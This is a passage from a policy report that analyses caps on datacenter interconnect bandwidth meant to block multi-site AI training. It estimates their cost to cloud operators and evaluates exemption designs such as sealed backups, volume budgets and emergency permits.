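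| Text failover for 100,000 accelerators, higher estimate | 67 Gbps | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| One remote copy of 100 PB that changes by 1% a day | 93 Gbps | 43 seconds | 4.3 minutes |

A regulator can't prevent training by setting the cap so that commerce uses all of it. An accelerator doesn't serve users while it trains, so a site that switches from serving to training frees the bandwidth its users were taking up. Operators also need spare capacity to clear replication backlogs, which would leave some of the allowance free on most days. To allow commercial traffic but stop training, a regulator would have to treat them differently, for instance through an exemption with its own limits.

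### What each cap would still hinder

A cap slows some kinds of joint training more than others. The next table shows how long one exchange takes to send using the whole allowance. The conventional exchange uses 16 bits per parameter and the low-communication ones use 4. The largest model has 60 trillion parameters, the size Lucid Computing uses for a hypothetical next generation.

| Exchange | Size | 1 Gbps | 100 Gbps | 10 Tbps |
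|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 1 trillion parameters | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 2.7 minutes | 1.6 seconds |
| Low-communication, 12 billion | 6 GB | 48 seconds | 0.5 seconds | Under 0.01 seconds |
| Low-communication, 1 trillion | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 40 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Low-communication, 6 trillion | 3 TB | 6.7 hours | 4 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| Low-communication, 60 trillion | 30 TB | 2.8 days | 40 minutes | 24 seconds |

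At 10 Tbps, hardly anything is out of reach, including conventional training of a trillion-parameter model.

At 100 Gbps, conventional training of the same model would take about 16 times as long, similar to the slowdown Google measured. With low-communication training, the sites could exchange updates every 40 seconds, or about every four steps. Even for a 6-trillion-parameter model, they could exchange updates about every 24 ten-second steps, the interval Google used in its experiments. Steps for a model that large might well take longer than ten seconds, in which case the cap would matter even less.

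The 1 Gbps cap is a more serious obstacle to training. A 12-billion-parameter model would still fit easily, but a trillion-parameter model would need intervals of about 400 steps between exchanges. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used longer intervals, but only on a much smaller model. A 6-trillion-parameter model would be limited to about 320 exchanges in a 90-day run, one every 2,400 ten-second steps or so. Google's results don't show that training would work well with such rare exchanges. But the cap would also cut a large site's text failover to a few percent of its capacity and make most replication impossible.

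Hardware failures could make a cap bind sooner than these routine exchanges suggest. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a group of accelerators that joins late or fails completely has to copy the parameters and the optimiser's records from another group, which together are three times the size of the model. For a trillion parameters at an assumed 16 bits per value, the copy is 6 TB. Sending it within a 1,000-second cycle requires 48 Gbps, 12 times the routine rate. The 100 Gbps cap allows this, but at 1 Gbps the copy takes over 13 hours.

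### Reinforcement learning

Link caps rely on training producing far more traffic than inference, and reinforcement learning reduces that difference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that reinforcement learning combines a lot of inference with a little conventional training, and that interconnect limits may not work against it. They did not test reinforcement learning and leave a full analysis to future work.

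If the attempts are mostly text, producing them on 100,000 accelerators should take roughly as much bandwidth as serving users, or 16 Gbps by the lower estimate. The accelerators also need fresh weights as the model improves. Sending 6 TB of weights to another site every hour would take 13 Gbps on average, which fits under a 100 Gbps cap. At 1 Gbps, a site's weights would always be at least 13 hours old. Attempts made with outdated weights are probably less useful, though how much less depends on how fast the model is changing.

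Sarbakysh and Moskvin raise a similar concern about LoRA, a method that trains a small number of parameters instead of the whole model. If these came to 1% of a trillion-parameter model, exchanging all of them at 16 bits each would mean sending 20 GB, which would take under three minutes even at 1 Gbps.

Developers usually apply both methods to a model that has already been through pretraining, the long first phase of learning from a large body of data. A cap that prevented joint pretraining would therefore still limit developers to starting with models that a single site can produce. That limit matters less as sites grow and can pretrain larger models on their own.

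### Scale, memory and cost

The main weakness in the sceptics' case is that nobody has published a low-communication run at frontier scale. According to Rahman, the largest published DiLoCo-type run as of May 2026 was Covenant-72B, with 72.7 billion parameters and 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Meta used about 80 times as many operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model. Google's quality comparisons stop at 9 billion parameters, so applying them to a trillion-parameter model means extrapolating by a factor of more than 100.

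Some evidence suggests that the method would hold up at larger sizes. Douillard and colleagues report that Decoupled DiLoCo improves relative to conventional training as models grow. On text benchmarks it trailed slightly at 2 billion parameters and was slightly ahead at 5 and 9 billion. But quality fell somewhat when they split a 2-billion-parameter model's training among 16 groups instead of eight, a drop they expect larger models and more data to reduce. The lack of published frontier runs using the method is only weak evidence that it fails at that scale, since companies have commercial reasons to keep their largest training runs private.

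Memory is a separate barrier to training if the cap applies to pods. DiLoCo assumes that each participant can hold a full copy of the model and its training state. One of Lucid Computing's pods has 13.5 TB of fast memory, enough to run a 6-trillion-parameter model. Training a model ten times that size would take at least 480 TB, the fast memory of about 36 pods. The developer would have to split the model across pods, which would exchange intermediate results throughout every training step. Lucid Computing's random router would make this harder, because a pod couldn't reliably send its results to the pod that needs them next.

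Lucid Computing estimates that its design would make such a run at least 350 times as expensive. The estimate comes from the brief's AI-generated appendix, and nobody has tested it. The multiple shrinks in proportion as the cap loosens, so a cap of 10 Gbps per pod would reduce it to 35. The design offers weaker protection against models no larger than today's. At the brief's low figure of eight bytes per parameter, a single pod could hold the training state of a model with up to about 1.7 trillion parameters, not counting working memory.

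When the cap applies to the whole site, memory is no longer a barrier. The 1,390 pods of a 100,000-accelerator site together have about 18,800 TB of fast memory, enough to hold 39 copies of the 60-trillion-parameter model's training state. The site can therefore act as one very large participant in a DiLoCo run.

Supporters of caps can still argue that it is worth making training more expensive, even if caps don't prevent it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that a developer could make up for slow links by training for longer, but they think a reasonable limit would slow training prohibitively, such as by a hundredfold. They may be right about their own limit, which applies between nodes. With a cap of 100 Gbps per site, however, conventional training would take about sixteen times as long, and low-communication training might take hardly any longer. For a developer who switched to low-communication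 training, the main drawbacks would be relying on a less proven method and any loss in the model's quality.

Developers may adopt that method even without a cap. Google designed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly to keep training going when hardware fails, and its low bandwidth use is partly a side effect inherited from earlier versions. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could also drop failed chips and continue. A company that had already switched for this reason would lose much less from a 100 Gbps cap.

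## What the losses would amount to in money

There appears to be no published estimate of what a link cap would cost cloud providers or their customers. When researchers who favour caps call them cheap, they mean cheap to install. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list low cost among the advantages of their limits because a few engineers could set up the monitoring software in a couple of weeks without buying hardware. Lucid Computing proposes a cap of 1 Gbps per pod and expects operators that follow the rules not to notice it, but the brief leaves a full analysis of the effect on developers for later. Neither work covers links between sites or the value of the data they carry.

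Any estimate therefore has to combine the volumes in earlier sections with prices. Most of the prices below are assumptions, so the results could easily be several times too high or too low.

### Four measures of loss

There are four ways to measure the damage in money:

- Transfer revenue is what customers pay providers to move data between regions.
- Substitution cost is what operators and customers would spend to do the same job with less bandwidth, for example on disks, trucks or spare accelerators.
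- Idle investment is the money operators have put into fiber and optical equipment that a cap would leave unused.
- Outage harm is what customers lose when services stay down longer or recent data disappears.

Adding providers' lost revenue to customers' spending on substitutes would count some losses more than once. Suppose a customer pays a provider $2 million to copy data to another region, and carrying the data costs the provider $0.5 million. Under a cap, the customer ships disks for $2.5 million instead. The customer is $0.5 million worse off and the provider loses $1.5 million in profit, so their combined loss is $2 million. Adding the lost revenue to the cost of shipping disks would give $4.5 million.

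The costs of substitution and outages overlap because an operator that pays for a good substitute avoids much of the outage. Idle equipment overlaps with lost revenue because the equipment has value only if it will carry traffic in future. Idle equipment is also a one-off loss, while the other three recur every year. For any single use, the safest total is the yearly cost of the cheapest substitute plus any harm that remains after the operator adopts it.

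### Transfer revenue

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have long listed prices of around $0.02 per GB for transfers between regions in North America, and several times that on some routes between continents. At an assumed $0.02 everywhere, a link running at 1 Tbps carries 3.9 exabytes a year, worth about $79 million. A region that sold its entire allowance could earn at most $79,000 a year under a 1 Gbps cap, $7.9 million at 100 Gbps and $790 million at 10 Tbps. The 1.2 exabytes a day that Google's Effingo service moved would be worth about $8.8 billion a year at the same price.

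The $8.8 billion figure is almost certainly far above what the copying costs Google. By some estimates, the largest clouds charge five to ten times what smaller rivals do for taking data out. Transfers between a provider's own regions are a different product, but if their markup is similar, they would cost the provider $0.002–0.004 per GB, and Effingo's traffic would cost Google $0.9–1.8 billion a year. Spending on equipment also suggests that $8.8 billion is too high. Cignal AI's *coherent pluggable revenue approaches 2 billion in 2025* (2026) puts worldwide sales of optical hardware at $16.5 billion in 2025, with cloud operators buying 30%, or about $5 billion. Routers, fiber and undersea cables add to the cost, but one company's copying service is unlikely to cost more each year than all cloud operators together spend on optical hardware.

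Google wouldn't lose $8.8 billion in revenue either, because much of what Effingo carries is Google's own data, such as a search index, which no customer pays to move. Cloud providers also don't always charge for moving customers' data. Amazon, for example, adds no charge for rerouting AI requests between regions.

The list price of a transfer can be far less than what users would lose without it. At $0.02 per GB, sending a first copy of the 858 TB on South Korea's G-Drive to another region would have cost about $17,000. Keeping that copy current would have cost another $63,000 a year if 1% of the files changed each day. The civil servants who lost their files would surely put the damage much higher. Customers only pay for transfers worth at least the price to them, so the list price is a lower limit on what a paying customer would lose.

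### Disks and trucks

If a terabyte of disk costs $50–200 over five years, including its share of the server, power and building, an extra copy of 100 PB costs $1–4 million a year. If the cap applies only to long-haul routes, an operator could keep this copy at a nearby site.

Extra disks can replace other traffic as well. An operator that uses Apple's design to split files across regions would need about 90 PB more disk for every 100 PB of customers' data if it went back to storing full copies, which would cost $0.9–3.6 million a year. A film distributor could keep a copy of a 10 PB library in each region for $0.1–0.4 million a year per region. These amounts are small for a large cloud company, but extra disks can't replace the traffic from live broadcasts or content made for one person.

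Shipping data on drives is also cheap. The 3,334 drives needed to carry 100 PB would cost about $2 million at an assumed $600 each. Sending 100 PB over a network at $0.02 per GB would cost about the same, but if the operator used the drives for ten trips, the drives would cost only $200,000 per trip. Freight for a few tonnes of drives would add little, but paying technicians to connect thousands of them would add more.

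An operator could send each day's changes by courier. If 1% of 100 PB changes every day, the changes fill 34 drives. If each drive is away for a week, the operator needs about 240 drives, which cost about $140,000. Couriers and staff at an assumed $3,000–10,000 a day bring the total to roughly $1–4 million a year. Sending the same data over the network would cost $7.3 million a year at list price, so couriers might be cheaper for a customer who pays that price, although the copy would always be several days old.

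### Spare accelerators

A cap that forced providers to buy more accelerators could be expensive even if it blocked little data, because accelerators cost far more than disks. For example, three regions might serve the same AI model. Each region's demand peaks at 100 units at a different time of day, when demand in the other two is 60.

accelerators needed together = 100 + 60 + 60 = 220 units

accelerators needed apart = 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 units

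With links, the provider can put about 73 units in each region, and the busiest region sends its other 27 units of demand elsewhere. Without them, the provider needs 80 more units, or 36% more. Sharing therefore saves 27% of the capacity needed without links, close to the 25% that Xia and colleagues found in their small test.

If a unit is 1,000 accelerators, each region peaks at 100,000. BofA Securities' *2026年OFC展会前瞻*, an investment bank's preview of an optical networking conference, estimates $55 billion of equipment for each gigawatt of datacenter capacity. Assuming an accelerator and its cooling draw 2 kW, that is $110,000 per accelerator. The 80,000 extra accelerators would cost $8.8 billion, or about $1.8 billion a year over five years.

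Using the cost of delay gives a lower figure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt US datacenter more than $500 million over its lifetime. The extra accelerators would draw 160 megawatts, so at that rate losing their use for a year would cost about $800 million. Delay isn't the same as spare capacity, but both figures suggest a cost of around a billion dollars a year for three large regions.

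Under a 100 Gbps cap, the provider would avoid this cost if the requests were text, because the busiest region would send only 4.3–18 Gbps at its peak, depending on which earlier estimate is right. Under a 1 Gbps cap, the region could send away only enough work for 1,500–6,250 accelerators, so the provider would have to buy 61,000–76,000 of the 80,000 extra ones, at a cost of about $450–550 million a year for each region. If every request were heavy with images, even 100 Gbps would be too little, and the extra accelerators would cost about $260 million a year per region.

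Transfer revenue would reflect almost none of this loss. Even if the busiest region sent 4.3 Gbps continuously, the transfers would be worth only about $340,000 a year at list price.

The loss could also be much smaller than these figures. Compressing text to one bit per token would reduce the busiest region's outgoing traffic to about 0.3 Gbps, so providers would need no extra accelerators even under a 1 Gbps cap, though users might wait longer for answers. Providers can also use spare accelerators for training or for discounted batch jobs at night. Regions whose demand peaks at the same hour save little by sharing even without a cap.

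The loss could be far larger if the cap also counts traffic between an AI site and its users. Under a 1 Gbps cap, a site with 100,000 accelerators could then serve at most 6% of the text it can process. More than $10 billion of equipment would have to be used for something else, such as training inside the site. A regulator's choice of which traffic to count could therefore matter more than any of the prices assumed here.

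### Investment in fiber and optical equipment

Jimmy Yu of the market research firm Dell'Oro Group estimates that spending on optical equipment for datacenter interconnect rose 40% in 2025, and he expects it to rise another 40% in 2026 (Tomás, 2026, *AI boom reshapes optical networking as hyperscaler spending accelerates*).

Adding 40% to the $5 billion from Cignal AI's figures gives about $7 billion for 2026. Dell'Oro Group's own figures imply about $6 billion. Its *Optical Transport Equipment Market Forecast to Grow 16 Percent in 2026* (2026) predicts total sales of over $18 billion, and its *Optical Transport Equipment Market Grew 15 Percent Year-over-Year in 2Q 2026* (2026) puts cloud providers' share at 34% in the second quarter. Both calculations count everything cloud companies buy as interconnect. They also leave out equipment that telecom carriers buy to serve cloud companies. Ciena,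 one of the largest makers of this equipment, describes one such project in India in its *Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

Equipment from 2025 and 2026 therefore comes to perhaps $11–12 billion, which is roughly the most a cap could leave idle from those two years. This is small compared with the cost of accelerators. BofA estimates that equipping a datacenter of about 120 megawatts would cost $6–7 billion.

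It is harder to tell how much of the spending on fiber a site cap would affect. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers require 36 times more fiber* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to buy $6 billion of supplies from the glassmaker Corning, which disclosed two more deals of similar size with unnamed cloud companies. Much of that fiber probably goes inside datacenters, where AI hardware needs about 36 times as much as ordinary server racks. A site cap wouldn't affect fiber used there.

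Some of the spending is for joint training, which a cap is meant to stop. Companies don't seem to publish that share. In June, Ciena (2026) attributed demand to training, data ingestion and inference without saying how much came from each.

Training probably accounted for little of the total before 2026. Dell'Oro Group's *Optical Transport Market Grew to $16 Billion in 2025* (2026) treats links that expand AI datacenters across several sites as new for 2026. In Dell'Oro Group's *IPoDWDM Market Forecast to Grow at 27 Percent CAGR* (2026), Yu says operators rely heavily on current equipment to connect the front ends of cloud datacenters, the networks that face users and other services. He calls connecting the back ends, the networks between accelerators, "the next big thing". According to Statementdog's *Ciena Corp (CIEN) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a Chinese-language summary of an investor call,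 Ciena had multi-site projects with three of the largest cloud companies. Each was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Ciena expected most of the growth in 2027 and 2028.

Optics for multi-site AI training could make up roughly 29% of optical hardware sales by 2030. Cignal AI's *3Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways* forecasts that these optics will reach $9.1 billion that year, while all optical hardware grows 14% a year from 2025. Starting from $16.5 billion, total sales would reach about $32 billion, and training could account for up to 60% of the growth. These forecasts change quickly, though. In December 2025, Dell'Oro Group's *IPoDWDM Systems Market Forecast to Reach $4.4 Billion by 2030* (2025) put the 2030 market for optical modules that plug straight into routers and switches at $4.4 billion. Six months later, the firm raised that forecast to over $7 billion.

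Training's share would be higher if measured by capacity. Cignal AI says these multi-site designs need 5–20 times the bandwidth of traditional interconnect, so at a site with both kinds of link, 83–95% of the capacity would be for AI. Most of the equipment a cap left idle there would be equipment that operators had bought for joint training. Its owners would lose money, but the five commercial uses wouldn't be affected much.

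Owners could also sell some of the unused equipment. According to TelecomTV's *What’s up with… Optical growth, Scaleway, du* (2026), Dell'Oro found that optical equipment sales to North American cloud providers rose 75% in the third quarter of 2026. Yu thought they would have more than doubled if suppliers had kept up with demand, and manufacturers were starting to take orders for 2028. While the shortage lasts, telecom carriers and other buyers would probably buy unused modules. Fiber already in the ground is much harder to resell, and a cap on many companies at once would weaken demand for both modules and fiber.

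### Longer outages

Outage harm is the hardest of the four to price, and every input here is an assumption. Suppose the customers who keep a second copy of a region's data would together lose $1–100 million for each hour their services were down.

expected yearly harm = chance per year × extra hours down × loss per hour

If a disaster destroys a site once in 1,000 years, and restoring its data from shipped drives takes four days to a month longer than over an uncapped link, the expected loss is $100,000 to $72 million a year.

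Ordinary outages may matter more. A software fault or power failure can take a region down for hours without destroying anything. Customers with an up-to-date copy can switch to another region, but those whose copy is days old would often prefer to wait. If a region has one five-hour outage every five years, it averages one hour of downtime a year, and waiting costs those customers $1–100 million a year. An operator could avoid part of this cost by replicating payment records and other valuable data first.

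A site that sends its changes by truck would also lose three to seven days of data in a disaster. If redoing an hour's work costs as much as an hour of downtime, the lost data would add $70,000 to $17 million a year.

These averages understate the severity of rare disasters. At the highest assumed rate, a month of downtime costs $72 billion at once. Customers might reasonably pay much more than the expected loss to avoid that, as people do when they buy insurance.

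### Losses by use and cap

The table estimates yearly losses, in millions of dollars, for a hypothetical region with 100 PB of data and 100,000 accelerators. The data changes by 1% a day, and the region shares AI requests with two similar regions. Each figure is the cost of the cheapest substitute plus the remaining harm from outages, assuming that the use gets the whole allowance under the cap.

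| Use | Cap covers | 1 Gbps | 100 Gbps | 10 Tbps | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster recovery | All datacenters | 0.5–70 | 0–70 | About 0 | A disaster destroys a site once in 1,000 years |
| Disaster recovery | AI sites only | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Backups are on a separate network |
| Replication | All datacenters | 2–120 | 0–60 | About 0 | Outages cost customers $1–100 million an hour |
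| Replication | AI sites only | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Databases are on a separate network |
| Content distribution | All datacenters | 0.1–4 | 0–4 | About 0 | Disks can replace links, which excludes live and personal content |
| Content distribution | AI sites only | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Caches are outside the AI site |
| Inference failover | All datacenters | 0–550 | 0–260 | About 0 | Regions peak at different times and spare accelerators earn nothing |
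| Inference failover | AI sites only | 0–550 | 0–260 | About 0 | The cap doesn't count the site's own users |
| Storage tiering | All datacenters | 1–4 | 0–4 | About 0 | A terabyte of disk costs $50–200 over five years |
| Storage tiering | AI sites only | 0.1–1 | 0–1 | About 0 | Customers bring in ten 5 PB datasets a year, at $10,000–100,000 per shipment |

The lower figures for disaster recovery at 100 Gbps assume that the most urgent data is restored over the link while trucks bring the rest. The upper figure for replication assumes that the region has doubled in size and can send only half its changes. For AI sites, the storage tiering rows cover the cost of shipping training datasets, because archives can stay outside. The zeros exclude the one-off cost of putting storage on a separate network. If accelerators and storage share a network, the figures for all datacenters apply.

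At the high end, the loss from inference failover is larger than the losses from the other four uses combined, mostly because accelerators are expensive, even though replication moves much more data. This high estimate depends on the most pessimistic assumptions about traffic. With text requests and a 100 Gbps cap, the loss falls to about zero. Multiplying the table's figures by the number of cloud regions would overstate the total, since many regions have far fewer than 100,000 accelerators.

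### Who would pay

Providers with many regions would pay for most of the extra disks and accelerators at first. They could pass much of the cost on to their customers, because their main rivals would face the same cap. They would also win some customers from clouds that rent out only accelerators.

An AI cloud with a single site has no regions to pool and may replicate little data. It would mostly lose customers who keep their data elsewhere, but it could also lose business from larger cloud companies. TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* reports that Microsoft and Google are among the biggest customers of specialist AI clouds, partly because the specialists can get accelerators running sooner. Under a cap, a site that Microsoft or Google leases would be less useful for joint training with other sites, so they might pay less for it.

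Customers would bear most of the harm from outages. Cloud contracts usually compensate them for downtime with credits against their bills, and these credits are usually far smaller than a day's lost sales. A large bank could pay for a second site and its own couriers, but a small company would have to rely on whatever its provider chose to replicate, and might not find out what that was until the region failed.

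## Whether exemptions can be written that training cannot use

Exempting disaster recovery and replication from a 1 Gbps cap on all datacenters would save the hypothetical region in the loss estimates roughly $2.5–190 million a year. The exemption would leave the cap effective if the exempt links could not help train a model across separate sites. Otherwise, any developer could evade the cap by labeling its training traffic as backup.

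An exempt path must therefore be useless for repeated two-way exchange between accelerators at different sites, even if its user lies about what the traffic is for.

It is hard to say exactly when a path becomes useless for training. Ansari notes that nobody has published a quantitative analysis of which bandwidth thresholds would stop frontier training and still permit other large-scale computing. The best available guide is how often sites exchanged updates in published experiments. Google's groups of accelerators exchanged each part of the model every 24 steps, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two machines exchanged updates every 500 steps. At ten seconds a step, a 90-day run has about 780,000 steps, so these intervals would mean about 32,000 and 1,600 exchanges. Training could clearly use an exemption that allows thousands of exchanges. It probably could not use one that allows only a few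 dozen, but the evidence for this is weak because it rests only on the published runs having exchanged updates far more often.

### Why a declared purpose is not enough

The simplest exemption would list permitted purposes and ask operators to label their traffic, but an inspector could not check those labels by reading encrypted data, which looks random whatever it contains. From the edge of a site, the inspector can see only where the data is going, how much there is and when it moves. The cloud provider may not know what the data is for either, since some customers encrypt their files before uploading them.

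Operators could use an exemption for backups for training even if they label every transfer honestly. A copy of a training run's saved state at a second site is a genuine backup, so any reasonable reading of the exemption would cover it, but the copy also contains what the second site would need to continue the run.

Ansari reports that classifiers using measurements such as power consumption, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who deliberately disguise their work. Even at 95% accuracy, a provider running an assumed 10,000 jobs a day would misclassify about 500. That accuracy is good enough for deciding where to inspect, but not for deciding which traffic may exceed a cap.

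A declaration is still worth requiring, because it gives inspectors a specific claim to check and lets a regulator punish a false one. But an exemption also needs a restriction that works even when the declaration is false.

Published proposals contain early versions of four such restrictions: separate equipment, one-way limits, volume budgets and approved content. The proposals mostly concern pods inside a datacenter, and applying the restrictions to links between sites is new to this report. The emergency permits and sealed backups described below are also new, and nobody appears to have built or tested them.

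### Separate equipment

A regulator could exempt links that reach only equipment without accelerators. Storage servers, databases and video caches would have their own network, with unlimited connections to similar equipment at other sites. Any link from that network to accelerators would count toward the cap, even inside a single building. A developer could then send a training update to a remote storage server at any speed, but the accelerators there could read it no faster than the cap allowed. Under a 1 Gbps cap, reading a 3 TB update (the compressed size for a 6-trillion-parameter model) would take 6.7 hours.

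Lucid Computing's design applies a similar principle to pods, which may exchange only inference requests and answers with the outside. Operators would also declare each pod's local storage, which the rules would limit and inspectors would check.

Inspectors would need to check the cables as well as the software settings, because a cloud provider can change in seconds which machines its software lets communicate. Cankaya similarly argues that, for monitoring, the location of a wire is stronger evidence than the addresses in the data, and that physically separate networks leave fewer paths to watch.

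Separating the networks is expensive mainly at old sites that mix accelerators with other equipment. The operator also has to keep the two apart permanently, so a database company that later added accelerators to speed up searches would lose its exemption.

The main weakness is that a single overlooked connection can defeat the arrangement. An inspector has to find every connection, and older campuses have many, including separate networks for managing the machines.

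### One-way links

With Scher and Thiergart's separate limits on incoming and outgoing data, a regulator could set a very low outgoing limit for a pod that writes long answers, because the pod produces text slowly. For a whole site, the regulator could cap only outgoing data, so that customers could bring in datasets quickly and developers could load new models.

Exempting incoming traffic from the cap would barely help training. Sites that train together have to send updates as well as receive them, so the outgoing limit would still set the pace of their exchanges.

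An inspector can check which direction data flows without reading it. The strictest version uses a data diode, a device with a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. Most transfer software needs confirmation that data has arrived, so operators would have to change it to work with a diode.

A looser version counts the confirmations toward the outgoing cap. Assuming the receiver returns 64 bytes for every 3,000 it receives, 1 Gbps of confirmations supports about 47 Gbps of incoming data. A 5 PB dataset would then arrive in about ten days instead of 15 months.

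Two one-way exemptions can combine into a two-way path. A site with an incoming exemption for datasets and an outgoing one for backups no longer has an effective limit in either direction. One-way links between several sites can also form a loop, so a regulator can't approve each link in isolation. A simple rule would give AI sites exemptions for incoming data only and require exempt backups to leave from separate equipment.

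### Volume budgets

A third kind of exemption lets a site exceed the cap until it has transferred a fixed amount of data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest counting traffic over a longer period, or allowing rare bursts, so that operators can load models. Scher and Thiergart describe networking equipment with a physical switch that permits either a low rate, such as 1 Mbps, or a high one, such as 400 Gbps. Cameras and visiting inspectors could check the switch without seeing the data.

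The number of exchanges a budget allows is easy to calculate:

exchanges = budget in each direction ÷ size of one update

The length of an exemption window matters as much as how often it opens. If a site could use the high rate once every 48 hours, the interval Scher and Thiergart suggest for a pod, it would have 45 windows in a 90-day run. Sending a 6 TB model at 400 Gbps takes two minutes. A two-minute window could instead carry two 3 TB training updates, for at most 90 updates over the run. Hour-long windows could carry 60 updates each, or 2,700 over the run, which is more than Sarbakysh and Moskvin's interval would require.

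Budgets work for occasional transfers of a few terabytes, such as sending a new model, but not for most backups. If 1% of a site's 100 PB of data changes each day, the site needs to send 1 PB a day, and a budget of that size could carry 333 training updates daily.

The inspector only has to measure volume at the boundary and make sure that sites don't pool or trade their budgets. The operator loses flexibility. If it uses its budget to release a faulty model, it may have to wait two days to send the corrected one.

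A budget also becomes less strict as training methods improve, because updates shrink while the permitted number of bytes stays the same. If developers learned to compress updates to half the size without losing quality, the same budget would allow twice as many exchanges. The regulator would have to lower the budget regularly, and operators that had planned around the old figure would object.

### Emergency permits

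Operators need the most bandwidth after a disaster, when a budget for routine transfers would be far too small. A permit that temporarily raised the cap from 100 Gbps to 10 Tbps would let an operator rebuild a 100 PB copy in 22 hours instead of 93 days.

Such a permit would name the surviving sites, the replacement site, the volume of data and an expiry date. The regulator would base the volume on an inventory the operator had filed before the failure. Data could move only to the replacement site, and only into storage separated from accelerators.

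An inspector would need to confirm that the original site had failed, for instance from power records and a visit. The inspector would then compare the amount of data received with the inventory. These checks could easily take longer than the two hours in which US clearing institutions aim to recover, so the permit would have to take effect as soon as the operator declared a failure, before the inspection.

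In two hours at 10 Tbps, a site can receive 9 PB, enough for 3,000 updates to a 6-trillion-parameter model. If a permit allowed traffic in both directions, training could therefore use it almost immediately. Most of the protection against training use comes from the limits on direction and equipment, and the declared emergency mainly justifies the speed.

Operators should rarely need permits. If each of Google's 43 cloud regions had one serious outage every five years, as the earlier cost estimate assumed, the company would have eight or nine a year. Most of these would leave the data intact and require no large restore. An operator that asked for several permits a year would give inspectors good reason to look closely. The direct burden on an honest operator is small, since it only has to keep an accurate inventory and accept a visit at a very inconvenient time.

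The main weakness is political. An inspector who wrongly refused a request could prolong an outage at a hospital or bank, so inspectors would face strong pressure to approve everything. Under an international agreement, a government might also object to a rival's officials deciding how quickly its banks recover. Ansari describes a similar objection to chips that another country could disable remotely, which would give that country geopolitical leverage. Letting permits take effect automatically would ease this objection, but the system would then rely more on inspections after the fact.

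### Sealed backups

Unlike training updates, backups don't normally need to be read soon after they arrive. A regulator could therefore let an operator send backups at full speed if they went into storage that accepts new files immediately but releases them only after a fixed time, say 24 hours. The storage would open early in a declared disaster.

If two sites had to wait 24 hours to read each other's updates, they could complete about 90 exchanges in a 90-day run. If a server at a third site combined the updates, each exchange would involve two holds, and the number would fall to 45. The table shows other hold times, ignoring transfer time.

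| Hold | Exchanges in 90 days | Ten-second training steps between exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,160 | 360 |
| 6 hours | 360 | 2,160 |
| 24 hours | 90 | 8,640 |
| 7 days | About 13 | 60,480 |

A one-hour hold would be too short, since Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained a small model with longer gaps. A six-hour hold would restrict a 6-trillion-parameter model about as much as the 1 Gbps cap, which allows around 320 exchanges. A 24-hour hold would make the gap 17 times as long as in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test. Sites could send data more often than once a day, but everything they received would be at least a day old. This would probably make the exemption unusable for training, but that isn't certain because it is unknown how much such old updates would help a large training run.

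A hold does not increase the amount of data lost in a disaster, because the data has already reached the sealed storage. Suppose an operator sends its changes every 15 minutes and then loses its primary site. It loses about 15 minutes of changes, the same RPO as without a hold, but unless the seal opens early, it has to wait up to 24 hours for the newest data. Even synchronous replication could continue, because the sealed storage can confirm that it has received a change without letting anyone read it.

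The hold has a larger effect on the RTO. A standby database can't apply changes it can't read, so it would always be a day behind. Assuming it can process changes ten times as fast as they came in, it would need 2.4 hours to catch up after the seal opens, which misses a two-hour target. A clearing institution might avoid the problem by sending its records, which take little bandwidth, under the ordinary cap.

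Inspectors would check that data can't leave the sealed storage any other way, that its clock is accurate and that every early release followed a real disaster. They wouldn't need to read the backups, which the operator or customer could encrypt before sending. The operator would need extra storage hardware and would have to wait a day to test each backup.

Early release is the weak point. Each false declaration allows only one additional exchange, so limiting releases to a few a year and inspecting after each would keep the risk small. A lock that fails to open may be a more serious problem, because the operator would be unable to use its complete copy of the data. That possibility could make companies reluctant to rely on sealed backups at all.

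### Approved model files

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that an operator could first load a model onto a server the verifier trusts. The server would check that the file is allowed to go to the cluster and then forward it. Used between sites, this would let a developer release a new model everywhere without waiting for a capped link.

Deciding which model files to approve is difficult because a finished model and a half-trained one are both long lists of numbers, and inspecting a file might not reveal which kind it contains. A practical rule would require developers to register each model in advance. The server could then compare a file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with the register. Even a small change to the file produces a different hash, so a developer couldn't substitute another version.

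The protection comes mostly from limiting how many new files the regulator approves. If it approves one new version a month, a developer gets three in a 90-day run, far too few for ordinary joint training. Approving one every day would allow 90, as many as a 24-hour hold would allow. A cloud provider whose 1,000 customers each uploaded a model every week would need nearly 13,000 approvals in the same period. A regulator could hardly examine each one, so customers' models might have to stay under the ordinary cap.

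Developers also have to trust the server with their most valuable files. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) proposes a "neutral mutually verified data center" as a possible solution. The parties to an agreement would build and guard it together and use it to run checks on data that neither side could see. Nobody has yet shown that such a facility could keep secrets from the governments that built it. Until someone does, a developer may choose to let a release take a few extra days rather than use the server.

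### Which exemption suits which use

The table matches the six designs to the commercial uses. Training datasets have their own row because, unlike most data in storage tiering, they have to reach accelerators.

| Use | Direction | Tolerance of delay | Accelerators needed | Best-suited exemption | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster recovery | One way, reversed for a restore | A day for reading backups; little after a disaster | Neither end | Sealed backups, with emergency permits for restores | False disaster declarations |
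| Replication of live databases | One way, or both if both sites accept changes | Milliseconds to minutes | Neither end | Separate equipment | An overlooked link to accelerators |
| Content distribution | Almost all one way | Hours for films, seconds for live video | Neither end | Separate equipment with one-way links | Caches that share a network with accelerators |
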